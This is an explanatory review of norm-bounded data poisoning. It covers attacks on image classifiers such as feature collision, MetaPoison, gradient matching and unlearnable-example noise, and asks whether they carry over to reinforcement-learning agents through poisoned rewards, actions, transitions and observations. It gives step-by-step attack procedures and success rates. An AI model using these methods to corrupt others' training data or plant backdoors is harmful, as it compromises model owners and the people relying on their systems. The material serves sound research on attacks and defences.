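# Norm-bounded data poisoning: do attacks on image classifiers carry over to sequential decision-making?

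## What is a norm-bounded poisoning attack, and what can be poisoned in sequential decision-making?

In a data poisoning attack, an attacker alters some of a machine-learning system's training data so that when the owner trains a model on it in the usual way, the model behaves as the attacker intended. The first known case, according to the US standards institute NIST (2025), was a 2006 attack on software that learned to recognise computer worms. Image classifiers, programs that assign a picture to a category such as "dog" or "otter", have since become the standard target. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, found that the vast majority of the literature concerns them.

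A poisoning attack is norm-bounded when the attacker may change each data point by no more than a fixed small amount. The limit is a proxy for stealth, because a person who checks the training pictures should see nothing odd.

Many learning systems, usually called agents, make a series of decisions, each of which affects what they encounter next. Examples include programs that play video games, steer cars or recommend articles. Some attacks on agents resemble attacks on image classifiers, but others have no equivalent there, because an image carries no reward and does not change in response to what the classifier does.

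Poisoning happens before or during training, whereas evasion happens afterward, when an attacker alters an input to the finished model. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) showed that evasion works on agents trained to play four Atari games. Changing each pixel by at most 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, often cut the score by half or more. Evasion doesn't change the model, but a poisoned model can misbehave even on unaltered inputs. Changing a model's parameters directly is called model poisoning, which *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026) treats as a separate and less realistic threat.

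### Measuring the change

A norm measures the size of a list of changes as a single number. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 numbers, one each for the red, green and blue of every pixel. Image files usually store these numbers on a scale from 0 to 255, and dividing by 255 puts them between 0 and 1. The ℓ∞ norm of a change is the largest change to any single number. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is ordinary straight-line distance. The ℓ0 norm, which is not strictly a norm, counts how many numbers changed.

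Whether a poisoning attack counts as "small" depends on the norm used to measure it. If an attacker shifts all 3,072 values of an image by 8/255, or about 0.031, the change has an ℓ∞ size of 8/255, an ℓ0 size of 3,072 and an ℓ2 size of 8/255 × √3,072, or about 1.74. If the attacker instead pastes a white square of 3 by 3 pixels onto a black corner, only 27 values change, but each changes by the full 1, so the ℓ∞ size is 1 and the ℓ2 size is about 5.2. The square is about 32 times as large as the shift in ℓ∞ but more than 100 times smaller in ℓ0. *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff* (2020) accordingly bounds pasted patches in ℓ0 and faint, calculated perturbations in ℓ∞.

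### Poisoning as a two-level problem

The attacker has to choose changes whose effect shows only after somebody else has trained on them. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, write this task as one optimisation problem inside another. For a training set of N images xᵢ with labels yᵢ, and one target image xᵗ that the attacker wants the model to get wrong, it reads:

$$\min_{\Delta \in \mathcal{C}} \; L\big(F(x^t, \theta(\Delta)),\, y^{\text{adv}}\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta(\Delta) \in \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(F(x_i + \Delta_i, \theta),\, y_i\big)$$

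F is the model, θ its parameters, and L the loss, which measures how wrong an output is. Δᵢ is the perturbation that the attacker adds to image i. In the right-hand part, the victim trains the model by looking for parameters that fit the images to their labels, without knowing that some images are perturbed. In the left-hand part, the attacker looks for perturbations that make the trained model give the target image the false label yᵃᵈᵛ.

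The set 𝒞 defines the limits on the attacker. No entry of Δ may exceed ε in absolute value, and Δᵢ must be zero for all but P of the N images. The poisoning rate, P/N, is a separate limit from ε. Geiping and colleagues usually limit poisoning to less than 1% of the images and ε to at most 16/255.

The problem is hard because model training is nested inside the attacker's optimization. To find out whether a changed pixel helps, the attacker would have to train a model on it, and to improve the change using gradients, they would have to differentiate through every step of that training. Researchers have solved the problem directly for simple models such as logistic regression, but they use approximations for deep networks. *MetaPoison* (2020) estimates the effect of a change only a few training steps ahead, while *Witches' Brew* uses gradient matching, which perturbs the images so that their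 training gradient points the same way as the gradient of the attacker's goal.

### What the attacker wants and knows

An availability attack lowers the model's overall performance, so ordinary accuracy tests tend to reveal it. A targeted attack causes misbehaviour only on one chosen input, so those tests give normal results. A backdoor attack makes the model misbehave whenever the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. The attacker must therefore get the trigger into the training data and later into the input. According to NIST, backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that require control over both.

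An attacker can pursue any of these goals under a "clean-label" restriction, which means changing the inputs but not the labels, so a picture labelled "dog" still shows a dog. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) criticizes existing work for often allowing changes large enough to visibly corrupt the pictures, even in attacks called clean-label. NIST adds a caveat relevant to agents, which is that researchers had tested the main clean-label targeted attacks, with one exception, only on image data, where values vary continuously and the attacker can change them by tiny amounts.

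Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the victim's parameters or algorithm, and a black-box attacker does not. Many attackers have partial knowledge. In *Witches' Brew*, for example, the attacker knows the architecture of the victim's network but not its random starting values.

### Agents and rewards

Researchers describe a task of repeated decisions as a Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities (the chance of landing in each next state after a given action), rewards, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state. The return is the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones counting for less:

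r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The Q-value of an action in a state is the expected return from taking that action there and then following a given policy. In the discussion below, that policy is the best one.

*Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) uses a row of five squares as its running example. The agent moves left or right, with a reward of −0.1 for each move and 1 for reaching the goal at the right end. The calculations here use a discount factor of γ = 0.9 and, for simplicity, a reward of exactly 1 for the last step into the goal. Moving right is worth 1 on the square beside the goal, −0.1 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.8 one square further back, then 0.62, then 0.458 at the left end. If the agent moves left at the left end, it bumps into the wall, receives −0.1 and stays put, which is worth −0.1 + 0.9 × 0.458 = 0.312. The difference between the two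 values, 0.146, is the action gap at that square, and it is the smallest in the row. The attacker's goal in the paper is to make the agent bump into that wall repeatedly.

### Four things to alter

The attacker can interfere with this agent's training at four points.

An attacker can poison **observations** by altering what the agent sees while it stands on a given square. When observations are images, the bound used for image classifiers applies unchanged. For example, *Execute Order 66* (Foley, Goldstein and colleagues, 2022) uses an ℓ∞ bound to limit the change to each pixel of an Atari screen.

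**Actions.** An attacker can change the agent's action before it reaches the environment, for example from "right" to "left". *Provably Efficient Black-Box Action Poisoning Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Lai, 2021) measures such an attack by the number of actions changed, because there is no small change from "right" to "left". An attacker can also falsify the record afterwards. In *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Rathbun, Oprea and Amato, 2024), the attacker swaps actions in the stored data after an episode ends, so the agent learns from actions it never took.

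**Rewards.** The attacker adds 0.15 to the reward for each bump into the wall, so a bump now earns 0.05. Bumping forever is worth 0.05 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.5, which is more than the 0.458 for walking to the goal, so the best policy at the left end is now to keep bumping into the wall. On every other square, moving right is still better.

**Transitions.** The attacker changes how the environment responds to actions, for example by making moves right from the left end often fail. *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020) measures the size of the change by adding up the absolute changes in probability over all next states. If a move that always succeeded now fails one time in ten, the size is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2.

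Which of these an attacker can alter depends on the application. Sun, Huo and Huang (2020), in *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics*, give the example of a recommender system, where a fake click alters the reward, a false age for a teenage user alters the observed state, and an item inserted into the list of recommendations alters the action. Rakhsha and colleagues use the example of inventory management, where supply and demand determine the transitions, and an attacker might find it more natural to alter the transitions than the rewards.

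Terminology varies considerably between papers. Rakhsha and colleagues use "environment poisoning" to cover both rewards and transitions, while Liu and Lai count a falsified reward signal as "observation poisoning". "Targeted" is even more confusing. In work on images, a targeted attack is aimed at one chosen input, but Sun and colleagues use the term for forcing the agent to adopt a complete policy chosen by the attacker, which is a much larger change in behaviour.

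Poisoning an agent's training observations is the closest analogue to poisoning images, but surveys of training-time attacks seldom include it. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) lists rewards, actions and transitions as the common targets of poisoning, and mentions perturbed observations only as a way to mislead an agent at decision time.

### Three kinds of victim

An online reinforcement learner gathers its own data by acting during training, while an offline one learns from a fixed dataset of states, actions and rewards that somebody else collected. Behaviour cloning does not use rewards. The model learns to reproduce an expert's action in each recorded state, just as a classifier learns to reproduce a label.

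| What the attacker alters | Online reinforcement learning | Offline reinforcement learning | Behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations | As they reach the agent | In the dataset | In the demonstrations |
| Actions | On the way to the environment, or in stored data | In the dataset | In the demonstrations, but then the attack is no longer clean-label |
| Rewards | As they reach the agent | In the dataset | No rewards exist |
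| Transitions | In the training environment | Only as recorded next states | Play no part in training |

Image attacks should therefore carry over most easily to behaviour cloning and least easily to online learning. Sun and colleagues explain that an attacker poisoning images can inspect the entire dataset before training starts, whereas an online learner's future data do not exist yet and will depend on how the agent responds to the poison it has already received. The attacker therefore faces a sequence of two-level problems instead of one. Their attacker may poison only a limited number of training rounds and may change the data in each by only a limited amount. A short-sighted attacker can even help the victim. In one of their examples, an attacker lures the agent into the action with the lower immediate reward, but that action eventually leads to a state with a much higher reward.

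"White-box" is ambiguous in sequential decision-making because an attacker may know the learner, the environment (the MDP), or both. The white-box attacker in Zhang and colleagues knows both the MDP and the learner's algorithm, while the one in Sun and colleagues knows the learner but not the MDP. Rakhsha and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the MDP but not the learner's algorithm, which later work also calls white-box. The black-box attacker in Xu, Zeng and Singh (2022), *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, knows neither.

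### Bounding a change to the rewards

A reward is a single number, so the norms used to measure changes to an image are applied here to the sequence of reward changes over training. Zhang and colleagues limit the change in reward at each step to Δ, which is an ℓ∞ bound over time. Xu and colleagues use the same limit and also count the corrupted steps (the ℓ0 norm). In *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2022) sum the absolute changes over all steps (the ℓ1 norm).

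The same attack can look small or large depending on the norm used to measure it. An attacker who changes the reward by 0.1 on 2% of a million training steps alters 20,000 rewards, for a total change of 2,000. A single change of 2,000 would have the same total, but any check on individual rewards would catch it.

Another kind of limit applies to the altered reward rather than to the size of the change. Rathbun and colleagues require every altered reward to stay between the lowest and highest values the environment normally gives, because many training programs clip rewards to a fixed interval, which erases any excess, and because a one-line check would flag an impossible value. This limit neither implies the per-step bound nor follows from it. With normal rewards between 0 and 1, raising a 1 to 1.1 respects a per-step bound of 0.1 but leaves the range, while replacing a 0 with a 1 stays in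 the range but exceeds the bound. The bonus of 0.15 for bumping into the wall stays within the range, because the resulting reward of 0.05 lies between −0.1 and 1. However, Rangi and colleagues proved that under this limit, changing rewards alone no longer guarantees that an attack succeeds.

### Two meanings of "transfer"

Researchers say that an attack transfers when a method designed for one kind of learning also works in another (carrying over), or when a batch of poison made with one model also works on a separately trained model (transfer across models). Black-box attackers usually depend on transfer across models. They train a surrogate, a stand-in for the victim's model, and make their poison against that.

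A poisoning method can carry over from image classification to sequential decision-making even if the poison it produces does not transfer between agents. Foley and colleagues got gradient matching, a method from image classification, to work on Atari agents whose parameters they could read. But the poison failed when they made it with one agent and used it on another, even when they altered every training observation by up to 8/255. By contrast, Huang and colleagues' evasion perturbations had kept much of their effect on separately trained Atari agents.

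## How do small perturbations poison an image classifier?

Solving the two-level problem exactly means differentiating through the victim's whole chain of training steps, and repeating this after every improvement to the poison. *MetaPoison* puts that chain at roughly 100,000 steps for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes, with 50,000 for training. Ordinary software for computing gradients stores the intermediate results of every operation. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, estimate that storing these results would take terabytes even for MNIST, a simple collection of handwritten digits.

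Apart from the memory problem, the attacker can't know the victim's random starting parameters or the order in which the images will be shuffled, so poison computed exactly for one training run may be useless for the next. In the *MetaPoison* experiments, poison optimised against a single network fitted that network's weights at that moment and failed to steer newly initialised networks. The attacker needs poison that works reasonably well on any run, and an approximation may be good enough.

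### Feature collision

One early shortcut ignores the training process altogether. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, work with the outputs of the network's second-to-last layer. These outputs, called features, summarise an image before the last layer turns them into a class. The attacker picks a target image t, say a fish, and a base image b from the class that the fish should end up in, say a dog. With f(x) for the features of image x, the poison is

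$$p = \arg\min_x \; \|f(x) - f(t)\|_2^2 + \beta\,\|x - b\|_2^2$$

The first term pulls the poison's features towards those of the fish, and the second keeps its pixels close to those of the dog. A person will label the result "dog" because it looks like one. When the victim trains on it, the boundary between the two classes has to shift to put the poison on the dog side, and the fish next to it in feature space usually ends up there too.

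This works extremely well if the features stay fixed, for example when the victim retrains only the last layer of a network somebody else trained. Shafahi and colleagues ran 1,099 such attacks, each with a different target and a single poisoned image, and all of them succeeded. Overall accuracy fell by 0.2 points on average. The success rate was still 100% when they replaced the penalty β with a hard ℓ∞ bound of 2/255. However, the conditions favored the attack, because the last layer had 2,048 adjustable weights and only 1,801 training images, so it could fit every image, including the poison.

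When the victim retrains all the layers, the poison's features no longer match the target's. The early layers adjust until the poison's features are back among those of the other dogs, and the boundary barely moves. When only the last layer could change, the boundary rotated by 23 degrees on average. Shafahi and colleagues still reached success rates of up to 60% with all layers retrained, but they needed to use about 50 poisoned images and blend a faint copy of the target into each. At 30% opacity, blending can change a pixel value by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, nearly ten times the usual bound of 8/255. Two later variants, convex polytope and bullseye polytope, surround the target's features with those of several poisons instead of matching each poison's features to the target's.

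### Looking a few steps ahead

*MetaPoison* returns to the two-level problem but cuts the chain short. Starting from some parameters θ₀, it simulates two training steps with the poisoned images X in the data, and then adjusts the poison to lower the attacker's loss at the end of those steps:

$$\theta_1 = \theta_0 - \alpha \nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}}(X;\theta_0), \qquad \theta_2 = \theta_1 - \alpha \nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}}(X;\theta_1), \qquad X \leftarrow X - \eta\, \nabla_X L_{\text{adv}}(\theta_2)$$

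L_adv is the loss on the target image with the false label, and α and η are step sizes. To keep the poison from fitting only one network, the method averages L_adv over 24 networks at different stages of training. Between updates to the poison, it trains each network for one more epoch (a full pass through the data). When a network reaches the end of training, the method restarts it from random parameters. The method simulates only two steps because numerical errors grow with each step and most of the useful gradient comes from the first few.

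*MetaPoison* was the first clean-label attack to succeed against deep networks trained from scratch. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, it succeeded in 40% to 90% of cases, depending on the network and the pair of classes, while feature collision never succeeded. The attack combined added noise of up to 8/255 with a small shift in colours, so its perturbations went slightly beyond a pure ℓ∞ bound. Making 500 poisoned images took about six hours on one graphics processor (GPU). That is practical for CIFAR-10, but Geiping and colleagues equate the computation to about 8,900 epochs of ordinary training, which rules the method out for much larger datasets.

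### Gradient matching

If the attacker could break the rules, the attack would be easy: add the target image to the training set with the false label. Gradient matching tries to get the same effect from images that look normal and have correct labels. In the notation of the two-level problem, the target gradient is

$$g_{\text{adv}}(\theta) = \nabla_\theta L\big(F(x^t,\theta),\, y^{\text{adv}}\big)$$

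Training on the mislabelled target would move the parameters in the direction opposite to this gradient. The P poisoned images contribute

$$g_{\text{poison}}(\Delta,\theta) = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P} \nabla_\theta L\big(F(x_i+\Delta_i,\theta),\, y_i\big)$$

If the two were equal for every θ that occurs during training, then training on the poison would be the same as training on the mislabelled target. No small perturbation can achieve that, partly because the length of the gradients varies enormously over the course of training. Geiping and colleagues therefore match only the direction, by minimising

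$$\mathcal{B}(\Delta,\theta) = 1 - \frac{\langle g_{\text{adv}}(\theta),\, g_{\text{poison}}(\Delta,\theta)\rangle}{\|g_{\text{adv}}(\theta)\|\;\|g_{\text{poison}}(\Delta,\theta)\|}$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, so 𝓑 is 0 when they point in the same direction, 1 when they are at right angles, and 2 when they point in opposite directions.

The attack then runs as follows:

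1. The attacker takes a network already trained on clean data and keeps its parameters θ fixed.
2. The attacker picks P training images from the class yᵃᵈᵛ and adds random noise within the bound.
3. At each step, the attacker shifts, crops and flips the images at random, as the victim will probably do, and computes 𝓑.
4. The attacker nudges every pixel value in the direction that lowers 𝓑 and then projects the result back onto the ε-ball. For an ℓ∞ bound, this just means resetting any entry of Δ above ε to ε, and any entry below −ε to −ε.
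5. After 250 such steps, the attacker starts again from new noise, eight times in all, and keeps the perturbations with the lowest 𝓑.

Each step uses only the poisoned images and simulates no training, so the attack takes little compute. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 16/255, poison made without the random crops and flips succeeded every time against victims that didn't use them either, but only 32.5% of the time against victims that did. Including them in the attack raised the rate to 91%. Matching the gradients' lengths as well as their directions lowered it to 61%.

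This derivation requires inputs that the attacker can change by tiny amounts, a loss that the victim minimises by following gradients, and a chosen wrong output. None of these is specific to images, so Foley and colleagues could apply the derivation to Atari agents.

### When does ordinary training serve the attacker?

Proposition 1 in the same paper gives a condition under which an ordinary training step lowers the attacker's loss. Let 𝓛 be the victim's training loss on the poisoned dataset and 𝓛_adv the attacker's loss. Suppose that the gradient of 𝓛_adv changes by at most Λ times the distance that the parameters move. The victim takes the step θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − αₖ∇𝓛(θₖ). Write aₖ for the length of the attacker's gradient ∇𝓛_adv(θₖ), vₖ for the length of the victim's gradient ∇𝓛(θₖ), and γₖ for the angle between them. Smoothness then gives

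$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta_{k+1}) \le \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta_k) - \alpha_k a_k v_k \cos\gamma_k + \alpha_k^2 \Lambda v_k^2$$

The middle term is what the attacker gains from the alignment, and the last term is the most that curvature can take back. The gain is larger whenever

$$\alpha_k \Lambda < \frac{a_k}{v_k}\cos\gamma_k$$

The paper's main text inverts this ratio, but the proof in its appendix states it correctly. The proposition also requires a small safety margin. If the condition holds with that margin and the cosine eventually stays above some fixed positive number, the gradient of the attacker's loss shrinks to zero, so the victim's training settles at a stationary point of that loss. This doesn't guarantee that the attack succeeds, because the attacker's loss may still be high at that point.

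The condition helps explain why slight alignment can be enough. Late in training, the victim's own gradient is small because the model already fits its data, while the target's gradient may still be large. If the target's gradient is 20 times as large, a cosine of 0.05 between the two gradients satisfies the condition for any step with αₖΛ below 1.

There is a gap between the proposition and the attack, because γₖ involves the gradient of the whole training set, and the attacker controls only about 1% of that set. Geiping and colleagues measured the alignment during training. With clean data, it turned negative after an early phase, so normal training pushed the target away from the false label. With poisoned data, it stayed positive throughout.

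### Why the poison survives a new initialisation

The proposition requires alignment at nearly every step of the victim's training, but the attacker has optimised it for only one set of parameters, from a network the victim will never use. Geiping and colleagues use a limiting case to explain why the alignment still carries over to the victim's network. Without any bound, the best poison is the target image itself, whose gradient matches the target gradient for every θ. A bounded perturbation presumably achieves a partial match, and a larger ε a closer one. The random crops and flips also help, because they stop the perturbation from depending on exact pixel positions.

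Each CIFAR-10 success rate in the paper is an average over victims with new random parameters, usually eight for each of ten targets. On ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, the victim also trained without a random part of its data, including some of the poison. The attack still worked in all five runs with half of the data removed, and in three of five with 70% removed.

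The method stood out most on ImageNet. The attack compromised a ResNet-34, a widely used 34-layer network, by altering 0.1% of the images and changing each pixel value by at most 8 out of 255. Against the smaller ResNet-18, altering 0.05% of the images succeeded for eight of ten targets, with one victim model per target. Creating the poison took less than four GPU-hours, whereas the authors estimate that *MetaPoison* would need over 500 GPU-days, at least 3,000 times as long.

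On CIFAR-10, with 1% of the images poisoned, ε = 16/255 and a ResNet-18 as the victim, gradient matching succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 42.5% for *MetaPoison*, 3.75% for bullseye polytope and 1.25% for feature collision. Accuracy on other images fell by about 0.1 points. When the attacker split the same 1% among four target images, the success rate for each fell to 36%. Google's commercial Cloud AutoML service, which hides its models from users, was harder to fool. Even with ε raised to 32/255, the false label ranked first in one run out of five, but it reached the top five every time.

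### The same attacks under common conditions

Earlier papers on poisoning had tested their attacks on different networks, datasets and perturbation sizes. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the original experiments for four attacks, then changed one condition at a time. The attacks were feature collision, convex polytope and two backdoor attacks whose training images show no obvious trigger. The clean-label backdoor perturbs images to make them hard for the network to classify, then adds a patch. The hidden-trigger backdoor is a version of feature collision in which the poison's features imitate those of an image with the trigger.

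Most of the changes were ones an ordinary victim would make anyway. Networks trained with stochastic gradient descent, the standard method for image networks, were significantly harder to poison than those trained with Adam, another optimiser. Random crops and flips cut the success rate of feature collision from 92% to 51% and that of convex polytope from 88% to 19%. Reducing ε to 8/255 weakened every attack. Some of the original "clean-label" images had been so distorted that a cat was unrecognisable. When the victim used a different architecture from the attacker's, three of the four attacks succeeded less than 20% of the time. Mirroring the target image cut feature collision's success rate to 7%, so it would be hard to hide a physical object from a camera this way.

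The authors then set up a common benchmark with random targets, ε = 8/255 and 100 trials for most attacks, and added two attacks, bullseye polytope and gradient matching. The table shows success rates in percent. "Last layer" means the victim retrains only the last layer of an existing network, which the attacker may or may not know.

| Attack | Original set-up, rebuilt | CIFAR-10, last layer, known network | CIFAR-10, last layer, unknown network | CIFAR-10, from scratch | TinyImageNet, from scratch |
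|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 92 | 22 | 7 | 1.3 | 4 |
| Convex polytope | 88 | 33 | 7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Bullseye polytope | – | 85 | 8.5 | 2.3 | 44 |
| Gradient matching | – | – | – | 26 | 32 |
| Clean-label backdoor | 86 | 5 | 6.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 69 | 10 | 9.5 | 2.7 | 0 |

Gradient matching was the only attack that had much effect on networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, though bullseye polytope beat it on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. Gradient matching's 26% success rate on CIFAR-10 is an average over three architectures. When Geiping and colleagues ran this benchmark themselves, poison made with one ResNet-18 succeeded 45% of the time against other ResNet-18s but only 8% of the time against VGG11, an older design. Making the poison with six networks of three kinds raised the success rate against VGG11 to 35%.

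Schwarzschild and colleagues also questioned whether the poisoning rate measures an attacker's effort. When they kept the rate at 1% and varied the size of the dataset, the attacks' success rates changed with no consistent trend. A poisoning rate that works on 50,000 images is therefore of little use for predicting one that would work on 400 million.

### Targeted attacks in 2025 and 2026

The methods have changed little. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned data, still uses feature collision, bullseye polytope and gradient matching as its representative targeted attacks. Backdoor attacks have borrowed both feature matching and gradient matching, according to *Checkerboard* (2026). That paper instead derives a fixed trigger pattern from a formula, without any training.

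Researchers have changed how they measure success. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied gradient matching to 100 CIFAR-10 pictures of planes. They tried all nine false labels for each picture, with 1% of the training data poisoned and eight victims per attack. The average success rate was 79%, but results varied widely. The attack worked on all eight victims in 59% of cases and on three or fewer in 17%.

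This average isn't comparable with the benchmark's 26%, which covers three architectures and random pairs of classes. It also assumes an attacker who knows the victim's architecture and training scheme.

The difference depends largely on how reliably clean models classify the target. Xu and colleagues trained 100 clean networks and recorded how often each picture received the right label, counting every epoch of every run. The attack succeeded 47% of the time on the 50 planes that were labeled correctly most often, and 94% of the time on the 50 labeled correctly least often. Some of the successes in the second group required no attack, because the clean model already gave the false label the attacker wanted. Across all ten classes, this was true of 1,135 of the 9,000 combinations of picture and label.

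The gap between hard and easy images widens as the poisoning budget shrinks. For pictures of dogs, an easy class, the attack success rates were 96% for the hard group and 99% for the easy group at a poisoning rate of 1%, but 26% and 66% at 0.1%. With a VGG-13 network, the attack succeeded on 9% to 22% of the hardest planes, depending on the false label, and on all of the easiest. The score was unreliable on TinyImageNet, where the pictures it rated hardest were in some cases easier to poison than those it rated easiest. The paper attributes this to the small number of training images per class.

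These experiments are small by current standards. *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* (2026) still tests its approximation of the two-level problem on MNIST, and the ImageNet experiments from 2020 remain larger than any by Xu and colleagues. Attackers could realistically reach much larger datasets. *SAGE* recounts that someone could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, a web-scale image dataset, by buying expired internet domains that it links to. That would be around 40,000 images, but the rate is a fifth of the one that compromised ResNet-18 on ImageNet. Given the benchmark's finding about dataset size, it's hard to say whether it would be enough.

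### Noise that makes data useless

Attacks that aim to lower an image classifier's overall accuracy are called availability attacks. Most grew out of efforts to protect data, so the "attacker" may be someone who alters their own photographs before posting them to stop companies from training on them. Other names for these attacks include unlearnable examples and generalisation attacks. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the field, prefers "generalisation attacks".

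Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, add noise that makes the training error smaller. They solve

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

Both minimisations reduce the same loss. The method trains a surrogate network for a few steps, adjusts the noise on every image to reduce the loss further, and repeats until the surrogate makes almost no errors. A victim model that later trains on these images can easily reduce its loss using the noise alone, so it learns little from the pictures. With noise of ε = 8/255 on every CIFAR-10 training image, a ResNet-18's accuracy on clean test images fell from 95% to 20%, compared with 10% for guessing. Using one shared noise pattern for each class reduced it to 16%.

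In *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) instead add noise that increases the error. They train one network on clean data, freeze it, and run an ordinary evasion attack on every training image while keeping the correct labels. This turns the two-level problem into a single-level one. With the same bound of 8/255, a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 95% to 6%, which is worse than guessing. Random noise of the same size only reduced it to 91%. On ImageNet, accuracy fell from 67% to 37%, and to 1.5% when the attack pushed each class towards one particular other class.

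The last variant suggests how a model can end up worse than chance. If the noise gives every picture of a hen some features that networks associate with ostriches, the victim model learns to associate those features with hens, and then classifies real ostriches as hens. Fowl and colleagues tested this explanation by relabelling the poisoned images with the class that the frozen network assigned to them. Models trained on the relabelled images did almost as well as models trained on clean data.

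Huang and colleagues had also tried error-maximising noise and found that it didn't stop networks from learning when each image had its own noise pattern. The number of optimisation steps seems to explain the disagreement. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) points out that the failed version used 20 steps per image, while the version that worked used 250. It also cites a proposed explanation for both kinds of noise, which is that they give the network a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the label more easily than the picture's content does.

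### Why almost all of the data must change

A targeted attack can work by poisoning less than 1% of the data because it has to move only one image across a decision boundary. An availability attack has to make the model misclassify thousands of images, and the model can still learn to classify them from any clean examples left in the data. Fowl and colleagues found that models trained on a mixture of clean and poisoned images did about as well as models trained on the clean images alone. Poisoning 80% of CIFAR-10 would therefore leave the victim with the equivalent of 10,000 clean images, which would harm the model but not ruin it. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) calls this the most important shortcoming of existing methods and designs an alternative for partly poisoned data.

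Face recognition is a partial exception, since each person is a separate class. When Fowl and colleagues perturbed only the photographs of the people they wanted to protect, accuracy on those people fell from 86% to 8%. The noise still has to cover the protected person's photographs, so clean pictures already in circulation would undermine the protection.

Training choices can also defeat these attacks. Stopping training early, at around the 15th epoch, defeats random noise that is the same for every image in a class, but not error-minimising noise. Adversarial training, in which the victim perturbs its own images anew at each step, weakens standard error-minimising noise, so researchers developed a version to withstand it. *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (2025) lists new work on shielding the noise against data augmentation. *Unlearnable Examples Give a False Sense of Security* (2023) argues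 that a determined trainer can make protected data learnable again. This matters a lot to people who use the noise to protect their photographs, because they can't update photographs that somebody has already copied.

Engstrom and colleagues present the strongest recent challenge to the idea that lowering overall accuracy requires changing nearly all of the data. They solve the two-level problem directly, computing exact gradients through an entire training run by saving only a few intermediate states and replaying the training in between. A run of 100,000 steps requires storing on the order of 50 states, instead of all 100,000, and repeating the training about six times. By changing 1,000 of 40,000 CIFAR-10 training images, or 2.5%, they reduced accuracy from 92% to 78%. The best earlier attack reduced it by less than one percentage point under the same constraints, so the improvement came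 from better optimisation and not from looser limits.

Those limits were very loose, however, since the pixels could take any valid value and the labels could change too. The attack was therefore neither norm-bounded nor clean-label, and the result does not show what exact gradients could do within 8/255. The method also needs a network whose training responds smoothly to changes in the data, which standard networks do not. Engstrom and colleagues made their poison on a modified network, and when they trained an unmodified one on the poisoned data, accuracy fell from 93% to 83%.

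## Does the same method work on an agent that learns by trial and error?

An agent that plays a video game from the screen is much like an image classifier. Its policy network takes in a frame and assigns a probability to each action, as a classifier does to each label. Foley and colleagues therefore tried gradient matching on agents that learn with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Their attacker alters only what the agent sees, within an ℓ∞ bound. Earlier attacks that taught an agent one specific misbehaviour had also altered its actions and rewards.

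The attacker picks a target state sₜ, which the agent does not meet during training, and an action a_d that the agent should take there. A PPO agent doesn't always take the same action in a given state, because it draws each action at random from the probabilities that its network outputs. The attacker therefore compares those probabilities with a distribution that puts 100% on a_d. The cross-entropy between the two, which is the usual loss for classifiers, comes down to

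$$L_{\text{adv}}(\theta) = -\log \pi_\theta(a_d \mid s_t)$$

where π_θ(a_d | sₜ) is the probability of the chosen action in the target state. The loss is about 6.9 when that probability is 0.1%, and about 0.26 when it is 77%. The rest works as it does for images, with PPO's training loss in place of the classifier's.

### Poison that lasts for one update

An image classifier goes through the same poisoned images in every epoch. PPO is on-policy, which means that it learns from data gathered by its current policy and then throws them away. Any poison in those data goes with them, so the attacker has to make new poison throughout training:

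1. The agent plays with its current policy and stores a batch of frames, actions and rewards.
2. The attacker reads the agent's current parameters and computes the gradient of L_adv.
3. The attacker perturbs a fixed share of the frames in many small steps, and keeps the version with the best alignment.
4. The agent updates its policy on the batch and discards it.
5. The cycle starts again with the new parameters.

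This is easier than poisoning images in one respect, because the attacker knows the victim's parameters at every update. But the attacker must be able to read those parameters and rewrite the training data throughout training. Foley and colleagues consider this more realistic than control over the agent's policy and rewards. Still, an attacker with this much access could perhaps edit the parameters directly.

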